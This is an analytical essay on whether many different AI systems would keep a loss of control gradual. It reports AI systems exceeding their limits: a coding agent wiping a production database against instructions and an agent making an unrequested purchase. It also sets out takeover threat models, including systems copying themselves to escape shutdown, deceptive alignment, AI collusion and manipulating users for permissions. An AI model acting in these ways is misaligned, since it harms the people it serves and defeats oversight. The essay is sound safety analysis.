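# Whether many different AI systems prevent a sudden loss of control

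## The claim that many different AI systems prevent a sudden loss of control

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, even once the systems are capable enough to resist correction. If developers fail at it badly enough, the result could be a loss of control, in which AI systems act against people and people can no longer stop them. Some writers on AI safety expect this to happen suddenly, through one failure that nobody gets a chance to repair. Others object that there are many different AI systems. Many developers train models, each model comes in several versions, and customers deploy those versions with different instructions and different access to the outside world. These writers argue that the systems will not all become dangerous at the same time, that none will be able to take over by itself, and that people will see small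 failures before large ones. Any loss of control would then be gradual and come with warning.

This line of thought is the diversity argument. It rests on five separate premises, and people can easily take good evidence for one as evidence for all five.

### The first critical try

The diversity argument is meant to answer a worry called the "first critical try". The best-known statement of this worry is in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group. The essay is a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. One reason is that developers must get alignment right the first time they operate a system at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, meaning a level at which a misaligned system kills everybody. Yudkowsky's examples include a system that can design molecular machinery and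 has permission to build it, and a system that can break out onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. Developers can survive mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them, but above the dangerous level, he writes, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors".

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having no second attempt at alignment. He does not claim that alignment is impossible, and he thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. He does not ask for perfection either, and would accept a powerful system that carried out some very large engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

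A *decisive advantage* (short for "decisive strategic advantage") is the ability to disempower humanity. A *control threshold* is the point past which people could no longer stop or correct a system, or a group of systems, if it acted against them. A system can be past its control threshold without having a decisive advantage. For example, if a system has copied itself onto servers in a dozen countries and nobody can find all the copies, people can no longer shut it down, but it may still be very far from being able to disempower them. The diversity argument depends heavily on this difference.

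The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the critical try to the first point at which AI systems hold a decisive advantage. Until then, safety can rest on the systems being unable to take control, but afterwards it depends on them choosing not to, because an attempt would succeed. Carlsmith also points out that a critical try is not always alarming. Drinking from a newly bought bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but people don't worry about it because poison is very unlikely. The moon landing worked on the first try because engineers had learned enough in safer conditions that resembled the real ones. A critical try is therefore alarming only if failure is reasonably likely and practice at lower stakes teaches too little.

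The word "first" refers to the first occasion on which people could not recover from a failure of alignment, not to the first general-purpose AI system. Developers have already built fairly general systems and learned from their faults. People may not recognize the occasion when it arrives, and getting through it safely does not remove the risk, since a more capable system may follow.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but argues that people can still learn about alignment from experiments and failures before that point. He thinks Yudkowsky often slides from saying that the first critical try has to succeed to saying that nothing can be learned beforehand. Defenders of the diversity argument go further than Christiano does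 here. They expect people to learn not only in the laboratory but also from AI systems' failures in the real world, each too small to be critical.

### The argument in five premises

In what follows, a *system* is one AI model as deployed, with its instructions, tools and access. Laid out in full, the diversity argument needs these premises:

1. Each system reaches its own control threshold at its own time.
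2. One system past its threshold cannot take control alone.
3. Systems do not fail from common causes.
4. Systems do not act together.
5. Early failures are visible, survivable and acted on.

The conclusion is that a loss of control would come gradually and with warning.

Suppose there are ten leading systems. By premise 1, one of them crosses its threshold before the others. If that system is aligned, nothing bad happens. If it is misaligned, it acts against people and they cannot stop it, but by premise 2 it cannot disempower them, because the rest of the world, including the other nine systems, is still too strong for it. A sudden and complete loss of control would therefore require several systems to fail at about the same time. That could happen because they share a flaw, which premise 3 excludes, or because they cooperate, which premise 4 excludes. This leaves only separate failures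 spread over months or years.

The argument so far supports "gradually" but not "with warning". For that, people have to notice the first failure, survive it, and change something before the next one. Premise 5 covers this step, and it is the only one of the five that is mainly about people. They usually correct the next system, since the first is by assumption already past correction and may stay at large for good.

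All five premises are matters of degree. Premise 1 is trivially true if any gap counts, because ten systems from different developers will never cross their thresholds at the same instant. The gap matters only if it is longer than the time people need to understand a failure and respond to it. Similarly, the premise about shared causes of failure has to be that they are too weak to make many systems fail dangerously together, not that there are none.

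### What happens when a premise fails

The diversity argument depends most on premise 2. If a single system can take control alone, the other nine do not matter, however different they are. Yudkowsky has this kind of case in mind, though he and the defenders of diversity can agree about timing. He supposes that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so as well. Several developers then reach the dangerous level at different times, as premise 1 requires, but without premise 2, every additional developer is one more chance of disaster. A forum question titled *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* makes a similar assumption. Contrary to the diversity argument, it assumes that at the critical moment there is likely only one system that is situationally aware, meaning that it understands what it is and what position it is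 in. The writer therefore doubts that several layers of defense would help.

Premises 1 and 2 also partly conflict. A long interval between the first system and the second gives people time to learn, but it also lengthens the period in which the first system has no rival of similar strength. The argument works best when the intervals are long enough for a developer or a government to learn but too short for the first system to win a contest for power. Whether any interval satisfies both conditions depends on how fast capabilities grow.

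Suppose instead that premise 1 fails, for example because a new training technique pushes every leading system past its threshold within a few weeks. The systems might still fail separately, for unrelated reasons, but people would not have time to learn from the first failure and fix the other systems. They would face several systems at once that they could no longer correct.

If premise 3 fails, having many systems gives little protection, because ten systems with the same flaw are little safer than ten copies of one system. A shared flaw is most dangerous when it shows itself in all of them at about the same time. If it appears in one system a year before the rest, the first failure is unusually informative, because developers then know what to look for in the others.

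Cooperation between AI systems, the subject of premise 4, is a more serious problem for the argument because it can also undermine premises 1 and 2. A group of systems can hold a decisive advantage that no member holds alone, and the early systems can wait for later ones before doing anything that people would notice. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to cooperate in this way. If there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, he thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Their different goals would not protect people much, since the systems can agree to divide the gains. Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building AI as a collection of separate services, thinks that people can prevent such collusion.

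Finally, the first four premises might all hold while premise 5 fails. Systems would then slip out of control one at a time, and people would either not notice or notice and do little about it. This loss of control would not be sudden, but it could lead to the same outcome.

### Where the argument comes from, and who leans which way

An early form of the diversity argument dates from OpenAI's founding in 2015. Sam Altman, a co-founder, compared AI with human society, where he said most people are good and collectively restrain the bad ones. According to Elektor, an electronics magazine, he expected "many, many AIs" to restrain the few bad ones, and thought this more likely than a single AI becoming a billion times more powerful than anything around it. His argument combines premise 2 with a hopeful version of premise 3. The comparison works only if most AI systems are good, and in this remark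 Altman offers no reason to expect that except their likeness to people.

A later blog post, *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (artificial superintelligences), reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that most systems are good. It compares the situation to nuclear deterrence. Just as an attack became suicidal once two powers had the bomb, a superintelligence that considered seizing control would expect others to oppose it and perhaps destroy it. The systems need not be aligned for this deterrence to work, but they must remain rivals, so the argument depends on premise 4, whereas Altman's version depends on premise 3.

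The most direct challenge came in 2020, when the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published a post about "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous" takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human abilities to far greater ones, and Hubinger asked how similar the systems deployed during that period would be, especially in how well aligned they are. He expected them to be very similar. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer would deploy many copies, and most other organizations would buy or license one. Competitors would imitate the method that had already worked, because a failed training run is too expensive. The first systems would then help build their successors and pass on their alignment, good or bad.

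Hubinger drew four implications:

- Aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist side by side. Either all of them are aligned to about the same degree, or all are misaligned to about the same degree.
- Systems so much alike will find it easy to cooperate.
- A warning of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only in order to escape correction, is unlikely. Deceptive systems could all wait and then act together, at a moment when people can no longer recover.
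- The alignment of the first advanced system becomes critical, since the later ones will probably share it.

The first of these contradicts premise 3 of the diversity argument, the second contradicts premise 4, and the third contradicts premise 5. The fourth brings back something like the first critical try, even if no single system could take over. Hubinger also distinguished the similarity of AI systems from the speed of takeoff and the number of developers. He found it quite plausible that takeoff would be slow and continuous and involve many organizations, but still be homogeneous. If he is right, the number of AI companies is weak evidence of how diverse their systems are.

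A long reply beneath the post objected that takeoff can only be homogeneous or heterogeneous in a particular respect. Systems might share their algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data, the narrower material on which developers train a model further for a particular use, and that might be enough to make their alignment differ. The objector did expect most systems to end up alike in alignment, but for the more hopeful reason that people would put in the effort to align them. This correction is useful, and it applies equally to the defenders of diversity. Differences in price, language or writing style support premise 3 only if they come with differences in how systems fail.

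Christiano supports the diversity argument in part, because he rejects the story of one all-powerful machine, but he doesn't accept that the alternative must be gradual. He thinks it very unlikely that doom will unfold rapidly from a single failure. He argues that before any system can use nanotechnology to overpower people decisively, other systems will either have killed them in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. He also doubts that early systems will cooperate by reading each other's code, as Yudkowsky expects more advanced ones to do, because early systems will be too messy. But he sees a good chance of an abrupt "coup" by AI systems, with little opportunity to resist. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence.

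In the forum thread *Given one AI, why not more*, one respondent thinks a balance of power is very unlikely and only the most powerful system will matter in practice. Another thinks collusion is improbable at the critical stages and guesses that several systems are better than one in the most likely scenarios. Neither gives much argument, and they focus on different premises, the first on the balance of power and the second on collusion. This mismatch is common in the debate and makes it hard to settle.

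Carlsmith's June 2024 essay separates the cases most fully. He thinks people can and should try to ensure that no AI system can ever take control alone, which treats premise 2 as a goal. But he distinguishes four kinds of decisive advantage, only one of which belongs to a single system. He considers the kinds held by groups harder to avoid, except where the group's failures are spread over a long period.

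Some support for premise 5 does not depend on having many different AI systems. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by alignment researchers at Anthropic, proposes that developers of early advanced systems focus on catching and fixing misalignment, even if they cannot solve alignment outright. A single developer with a single model could adopt this strategy, provided that the first failure leaves the developer able to correct it.

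## What a control threshold is and what counts as one system

The first premise of the diversity argument is that each system reaches its own control threshold at its own time. Checking this requires knowing what would put a system past its threshold, and whether, say, a chatbot and a coding tool built on the same model are one system or two.

### Ability, willingness and the strength of the defenders

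Suppose a system does everything it can to keep running and to keep people from changing it, while the people responsible for it do everything they can to stop it. The system is past its control threshold if those people would probably fail. Applying this test requires choosing a probability and a time limit, because there is no natural place to draw the line between a system that people would stop within a day nine times out of ten and one that they would find only half the time after a year's search.

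The outcome depends on what the system can do, what access it has, and how good the defenders are, so a control threshold is not a fixed level of intelligence. A model can cross its threshold without further training if an engineer gives it administrator rights on a network, and it may drop back below the threshold when the engineer removes them. Better monitoring raises the threshold for every system it covers.

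The test concerns ability, not willingness, so an obedient system can be far past its threshold. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), makes a similar distinction. It describes a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, and only a catalyst is missing. The catalyst could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault that is not misalignment. Stix and colleagues think such faults might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. If they are right, the earlier example of ten systems was slightly too optimistic in assuming that nothing bad happens if the first system to cross its threshold is aligned.

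A group of systems also has a control threshold, which depends on whether people could stop what its members do collectively. The group can be past its threshold even when no member is past its own. This can happen if the members cooperate, but their number alone may be enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a missile defense that can shoot down any one missile but not a thousand arriving together. Similarly, people might be able to stop each of ten systems if they had a month for each, but not all ten in the same week, because the same few specialists would have to deal with all of them. A member can also be past its threshold when the group is not. For example, people may be unable to stop one system but still able to shut down the other nine.

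Nobody can yet measure where these thresholds lie. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or how much of each would be too much. They also call loss of control a "creeping problem", because people may find it hard to identify when it happens, especially in advance. That difficulty would also make it hard to test claims that systems will cross their thresholds months or years apart.

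### Losing control by degrees

Official definitions differ on whether people can recover from a loss of control. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act describes the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter and requires that systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues point out that the European wording, taken literally, already covers ordinary accidents. In one of their examples, a coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

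To find out what researchers usually have in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then proposed three categories:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation.
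- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, and Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, and recovery is slow. Whether the AI system ever passes its control threshold depends on the time limit for stopping it, because people cannot stop it within a day but eventually do.

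These categories are useful, but the graph behind them can't separate severity from persistence. Stix and colleagues define severity as how many people a scenario harms and how badly, and persistence as how hard it is to interrupt. They use the same estimate of economic cost for both, so the two rise together by construction. The graph therefore can't show a system that nobody can shut down but that does little damage, which is the kind of case premise 2 is about. Stix and colleagues also leave human disempowerment out of their scope, so their scenarios don't cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose their say in what happens.

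Chin and colleagues go further in treating control as a matter of degree. They define being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so control is always relative to somebody and to some level of goal. A truck driver who skids on a wet road briefly loses control of the truck, but may still reach the destination safely, or may have a fatal crash. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, since disruption is enough. This is a much broader idea than a control threshold. For instance, a flood of AI-generated fake evidence could keep courts from working properly even if people could switch off every system that produced it.

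People can lose control partially or temporarily, and they often regain it. But some losses are different in kind because they also destroy the means of recovery. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the sinking of the *Titanic*. The ship could have stayed afloat with four watertight compartments ruptured, and would probably have sailed on to New York, but the iceberg ruptured five. Even then, enough lifeboats and a timely evacuation would probably have saved the passengers, so the loss became permanent for most of them only because they had no way left to recover.

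Regaining control of AI might become harder gradually, from restarting a server to spending years rebuilding a country's networks. But any recovery, however difficult, requires people who are alive, able to act together, and in command of enough resources. If they lose these, they cannot recover later. There is then a last moment at which they could still have recovered, even if everything before it was gradual and nobody noticed it pass. This part of the worry about a first critical try therefore remains even if control comes in degrees.

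### Hard cases in counting systems

Stix and colleagues use a definition of an AI system that includes its prompts and the databases it draws on, as well as its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They treat tools and permissions as features of the deployment. For the diversity argument, it makes sense to count these as part of the system too, because they help determine whether people could stop the system. Some cases are still hard to classify.

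If a developer runs a million instances of the same weights with the same instructions and access, they are one system. They all have the same flaws, although a flaw may appear only in the instances that receive an input that triggers it. The control threshold has to apply to the whole deployment, not just to each instance, because a million instances can look for security holes in a million places at once.

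If a developer fine-tunes one base model in two different ways, that produces two sets of weights and therefore two systems. They will usually have similar general abilities, so given the same access, they are likely to reach their thresholds at about the same time. It is less clear whether they would also be misaligned in the same way, because researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning changes a model's alignment.

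The same weights can also belong to two systems. One customer might use a model in a chat window with no other tools, while another lets the same model operate part of a power grid. The second deployment could be much harder to stop, so the two may well have different thresholds. But they share whatever dispositions the model acquired in training, so the pair supports premise 1, on timing, but barely supports premise 3, on common causes. An administrator could also remove the difference between them in an afternoon by giving the chat version the same permissions. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate users into granting such permissions.

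Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. If a company distills its model from a rival's, the two models have different owners and weights, so a market survey would list them separately. But the newer model learned much of its behavior from the older one and may have picked up its faults, so the pair counts as something between one system and two for premise 3.

A developer may use an unreleased model internally while offering a public version with more safeguards. These are two systems, but outsiders can see only the public one. The internal one matters more for the timing of thresholds if it is more capable and has access to the developer's own code and computers. Stix and colleagues list AI research and development as a high-stakes deployment setting, along with the military and critical infrastructure. If the internal model crosses its threshold months before any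 release, comparing public release dates will miss the crossing. Customers and rival companies also cannot help catch the internal model's failures, because they have never used it.

The correct number of AI systems therefore depends on the premise. For premise 3, it is the number of systems that fail independently, which is usually smaller than the number of product names. Counting developers doesn't give this number, because, as Hubinger allowed, many organizations could have much the same system and one organization could produce many different ones.

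### Different in what respect

In a long reply to Hubinger's 2020 post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote that he thought people should always say what systems are homogeneous *in*. When Hubinger mentioned that Christiano also expected a relatively homogeneous takeoff, Shah asked whether this meant homogeneous in algorithms, alignment or data. Hubinger recalled that the conversation with Christiano had been about alignment.

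How similar systems seem also depends on which ones are compared. Another participant argued that competing technologies tend to look alike, citing the fighter planes of the Second World War. The Spitfire, the Zero and the Me 109 came from three countries, but all were metal-skinned monoplanes with powerful propeller engines. Someone replied that fighter planes are very similar to one another, but vehicles in general are very different. For the diversity argument, the useful comparison is between systems that could plausibly become dangerous, since a system that only predicts the shapes of proteins adds little protection, however different it is.

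There are at least five respects in which systems can differ, and each bears on different premises.

| Respect | Premises | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1, 2 | Gaps in capability spread out the crossings, but a large gap makes it easier for the leading system to win alone. |
| Release date | 1, 5 | Time between releases lets developers apply what they learned from the earlier system. |
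| Disposition | 3, 4, 5 | Systems with different tendencies are less likely to fail alike or want the same things, and an impatient one may act early enough to give warning. |
| Access | 1, 2 | Tools and permissions affect both how hard a system is to stop and how much it can do alone. |
| Defenders faced | 1, 2, 5 | Strong defenders raise the threshold, limit what one system can achieve, and are more likely to notice a failure. |

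Release dates are the easiest of these to observe, but they are weak evidence about thresholds because a model can become dangerous during internal use or when a customer gives it new tools. Dispositions are much harder to observe, and two of the premises depend heavily on them.

Differences among defenders can also support one premise while weakening another. Suppose a bank with a large security team and a small clinic with none run the same model with similar access. The clinic's system will cross its threshold first. That spreads out the crossings, which supports premise 1. But the first crossing happens where people are least likely to notice it, which weakens premise 5.

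### Three companies and 88% of a market

Market shares give a rough idea of how many companies supply these systems. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the enterprise market for large language models, with Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller providers shared the remaining 12%. The estimate appears in *2025*, an annual report on business use of generative AI from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. It draws on a survey of about 500 decision-makers at US companies, who reported what share of their AI work used each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and checked the results against published financial figures.

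Dataconomy, a technology news site, describes Menlo Ventures as a major investor in Anthropic that led one of the company's funding rounds and took part in a later one worth $3.5 billion. This financial interest is a good reason to be careful about Anthropic's lead in the survey. It matters less for the combined 88% share, because counting some of Anthropic's customers as OpenAI's or Google's would not change the total. The total would be too high only if the survey missed customers of smaller providers.

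Other sources give a different order. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) uses records from more than 20,000 organizations that monitor their AI applications with the company's software. It puts OpenAI at 55.3%, Google at 13.1% and Anthropic at 7.3%. a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey by another venture capital firm, puts OpenAI at about 56% of spending. The three companies together have about 76% in Langfuse's data, compared with 88% in Menlo's.

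One way to compare these markets is to divide one by the sum of the squared shares, which gives the number of equally large companies that would make a market just as concentrated. The result is about three and a half for Menlo's figures and about three at most for Langfuse's. Langfuse's is lower because OpenAI alone has more than half in Langfuse's data, even though the top three companies have a smaller combined share there.

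Menlo's figures show the market becoming more concentrated. The same three companies had 69% of the market in 2023, and Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put their share at 77%. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports that the mid-year survey covered only 150 people, so some of the later rise to 88% may come from a change of sample.

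These figures don't count systems. Each company sells several models, customers deploy them with different access, and the figures omit models that developers keep for internal use. Market share is a poor guide to premise 2, because a system with very few customers could still be the first one able to take control. Concentration matters mostly for premise 3, since a fault in one supplier's leading model could reach a large part of the economy at once. Tully and colleagues count at least 50 AI products with more than $100 million each in annual revenue. Most of those products probably depend on models from the same three companies, even though the market may look diverse to a buyer.

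## How separate sharp thresholds add up to a gradual curve

Premise 1 of the diversity argument is about when each AI system will become too hard to stop. Market shares don't measure that timing, only roughly how many companies supply the systems. In a simple model that helps test the premise, every system crosses its control threshold suddenly, but the total across all systems rises gradually. Whether this makes people safer depends on how far apart the crossings are, how the damage from several systems combines, and whether one crossing makes others more likely.

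### From steps to a curve

If we plot whether a single system is past its control threshold, with 0 for no and 1 for yes, the line stays at 0, then jumps to 1 and stays there. This is a step function. The share of all systems that are past their thresholds can rise much more gradually. If there are a hundred systems and each crosses on a different day, the share rises one percentage point at a time, and the line looks like a smooth curve even though no system changed gradually.

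The shape of the curve depends on how the crossing times are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the share of systems past their thresholds at time *t* is Φ((*t* − *m*)/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A larger *s* makes the share rise more gradually.

With an *s* of 3 months, 2.5% of systems have crossed about six months before the mean, 16% three months before it, and half at the mean. The share reaches 97.5% about six months after the mean, so the rise from 2.5% takes about 12 months. The middle of the curve is still fairly steep, with about 13% of all systems crossing in a single month.

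If there are only a few systems, the total rises in steps rather than a smooth curve. With five systems, each one that crosses its threshold adds 20 percentage points to the share that have crossed. The steps are larger if one weights systems by how much people use them. Since three companies dominate the business market, most of the rise could come in three jumps.

In the model, with an *s* of 3 months, the first of five systems crosses on average about 3.5 months before the mean, the first of ten about 4.6 months before it, and the first of twenty about 5.6. Most systems are still under control at that point, which seems to help the diversity argument. However, adding systems also shortens the average time between the first crossing and the second, from about 2 months with five systems to 1.6 with ten and 1.4 with twenty. If people need three months to understand a failure and fix the other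 systems, a second system will usually have crossed before they finish.

The spread of crossing times also depends on how fast AI improves. If every system gains *v* points a year on some scale of capability, a system that is *d* points below its threshold will cross it after *d*/*v* years. The standard deviation of the crossing times is therefore the standard deviation of these distances divided by *v*. Differences in access and in the strength of the defenders also affect the spread, because they change how far a system has to go.

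If progress becomes twice as fast and the distances stay the same, *s* falls from 3 months to 1.5. The rise from 2.5% to 97.5% then takes 6 months instead of 12, and the first of ten systems crosses its threshold 2.3 months before the mean instead of 4.6. The warning time halves, but the time a government needs to agree on a response, say four months, does not change.

Progress has in fact sped up by about this much. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This shortened a 4-point lead from six months to a little over three.

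But the halving isn't automatic, because faster progress may also widen the gaps in capability. If followers copy the leader after a fixed delay, the gap in months stays the same and the gap in points grows. Deciding between these possibilities requires data on how far apart developers are.

### How far apart developers are

One way to measure this is by how long each model stays at the top. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after GPT-4, up to June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

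Seven weeks is a poor estimate of the gap between companies, though. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so some real leads lasted longer. It also counts a company overtaking its own model. GPT-5 led for 61 days until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, so that figure reflects how quickly OpenAI improved its own models, not how close its rivals were.

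It is more useful to compare when each developer first reached a single level of capability. By June 2026, seven developers in Epoch AI's data had released a model that scored at least 150.

| Developer | First model at 150 or above | Release date | Days after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 103 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 182 |
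| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 243 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 244 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 256 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 285 |

The standard deviation of these dates is just over three months, close to the value in the example above. But the dates don't look much like a normal distribution. OpenAI was about six months ahead of the average, while the last four developers arrived within six weeks of one another. The long first gap supports the diversity argument, although the bunching afterwards weakens it.

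These results are fragile. GPT-5's score is exactly 150, so raising the line by a single point would put it below the line. Google would then be first, followed by OpenAI with GPT-5.2. The first gap would shrink from more than three months to about three weeks, and the standard deviation would fall to about two and a half months. GPT-5's score is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 147 to 156, a range equal to nearly eight months of progress at the recent rate.

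The table also leaves out developers that had not yet reached the line, so the true spread is wider than three months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro narrowly missed it with a score of 149.7, and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9. At the national level, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Another important gap is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. The four-month figure favors the open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to have the higher score, the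 lag is six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the recent rate of progress, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, gives about seven months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the same kind of lag for hacking skills alone. The best open-weight model tested in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability, it performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

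The lag on cyber tasks was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and it has since shortened. Epoch AI's general measure of the lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. These figures don't settle whether faster progress shortens the gaps.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It warns that the result covers only cyber skills, and says it can't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later test suggests that at least one open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did not. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint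 British and American evaluation but was still far behind the leading US models.

Releasing an open-weight model also makes the curve steeper. Thousands of users can deploy the same weights with different tools and permissions on the day of release, and many of these deployments have weak defenders or none. The months of preparation come before the release, so if the model is capable enough, many deployments could cross their thresholds within days of each other.

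These measurements compare public release dates, so they miss models that developers use internally but have not released. Epoch AI notes that leading developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes partner organizations using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before its public release.

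Hidden models can make the true gaps longer or shorter than release dates suggest, or leave them unchanged. If every developer waited three months before release, the dates would all shift equally and the spread would stay the same. If only the leader waits, its true lead is longer than the dates suggest. If two companies reach a level in the same week and one waits three months to release, the dates show a gap of about three months when there was almost none. The figures above are therefore rough estimates of the spread in capability, and even rougher guides to control thresholds.

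### How the damage from several systems combines

Even if the threshold crossings are far apart, harm may not rise gradually. That depends on how much damage one failure can do and whether several failures are worse together. Suppose 20 systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing dangerously during some period.

The diversity argument is strongest when the total damage is just the sum of the damage from each failed system. For example, if 20 systems each serve one of 20 equal-sized banks, and each has a 1% chance of failing and stealing all the customers' money, the expected loss is 1% of the total. It would be the same if one such system served every bank. But a single system would have a 1% chance of taking everything at once, which is practically impossible with 20 independent systems. Losses usually come one bank at a time, and the other banks can learn from them.

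In the worst case, a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, for example if one system releases a new pandemic virus. If each of the 20 systems independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, compared with 1% for a single system. Having more systems makes the world less safe in this case, and differences in timing only mean that the disaster comes when the earliest dangerous system fails.

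Alternatively, a catastrophe may require many failures. Suppose a power grid fails only if at least half of its 20 control systems fail. The chance of that is about 2 in 10¹⁵, which is too small to worry about. Many real catastrophes would probably require more than one system to fail, but fewer than half.

The table shows how quickly the risk changes. The last column gives the average time between the first failure and the one that completes the catastrophe. It assumes instead that all 20 systems fail as soon as they cross their thresholds, with an *s* of 3 months.

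| Failures needed out of 20 | Chance, at 1% each | Time after the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | none |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.4 months |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.2 months |
| 10 | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 5.4 months |

If a catastrophe needs two failures, 20 systems are still more dangerous at these odds than one system that could cause it alone, because the risk is 1.7% instead of 1%, although people would have some time between the failures. If it needs three failures, the 20 systems are about ten times safer than the single one. Premise 2 therefore has to exclude a takeover by two systems together as well as a takeover by one.

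The power grid also shows that catastrophe can be sudden even when the number of threshold crossings rises smoothly, because the grid still works after nine failures but not after ten. Diversity gives people about five months to notice the failures accumulating and respond, though the collapse itself is still sudden.

The probability of 2 in 10¹⁵ for ten failures also holds only if the systems fail independently. If there were even a one-in-a-million chance of a common cause that makes all the systems fail, it would account for almost all of the risk.

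### When one crossing brings on another

So far, this section has assumed that the systems don't affect one another. In practice, a system that people can't stop might make others harder to stop, even if they have no motive to follow it. It could steal passwords that give other systems more access, or occupy the few specialists who know how to shut such systems down. Either would lower the control thresholds of the systems still under control.

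Even small effects of this kind can greatly shorten the time between the first crossing and the last. Suppose ten systems cross at the average spacing the model predicts, with an *s* of 3 months. The last then crosses about 9 months after the first. If each crossing brings the remaining ones forward by half a month, the gap falls to a little under 5 months. If each crossing brings them forward by a whole month, all ten systems cross within about 20 days.

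The collapse happens because the crossings in the middle of the sequence are only about three weeks apart. Once each crossing moves the others forward by more than that, the next system is already past its threshold when the previous one crosses. The result is a cascade, in which each system that acts makes the next more likely to act.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models cascades among people, using riots as the main example. A person's threshold is the number of others who have to join a riot before that person does. It depends on the costs and benefits of joining, such as the risk of arrest, which falls as the crowd grows. A person with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while a cautious person might wait for 80 or 90 others.

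Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 people are rioting.

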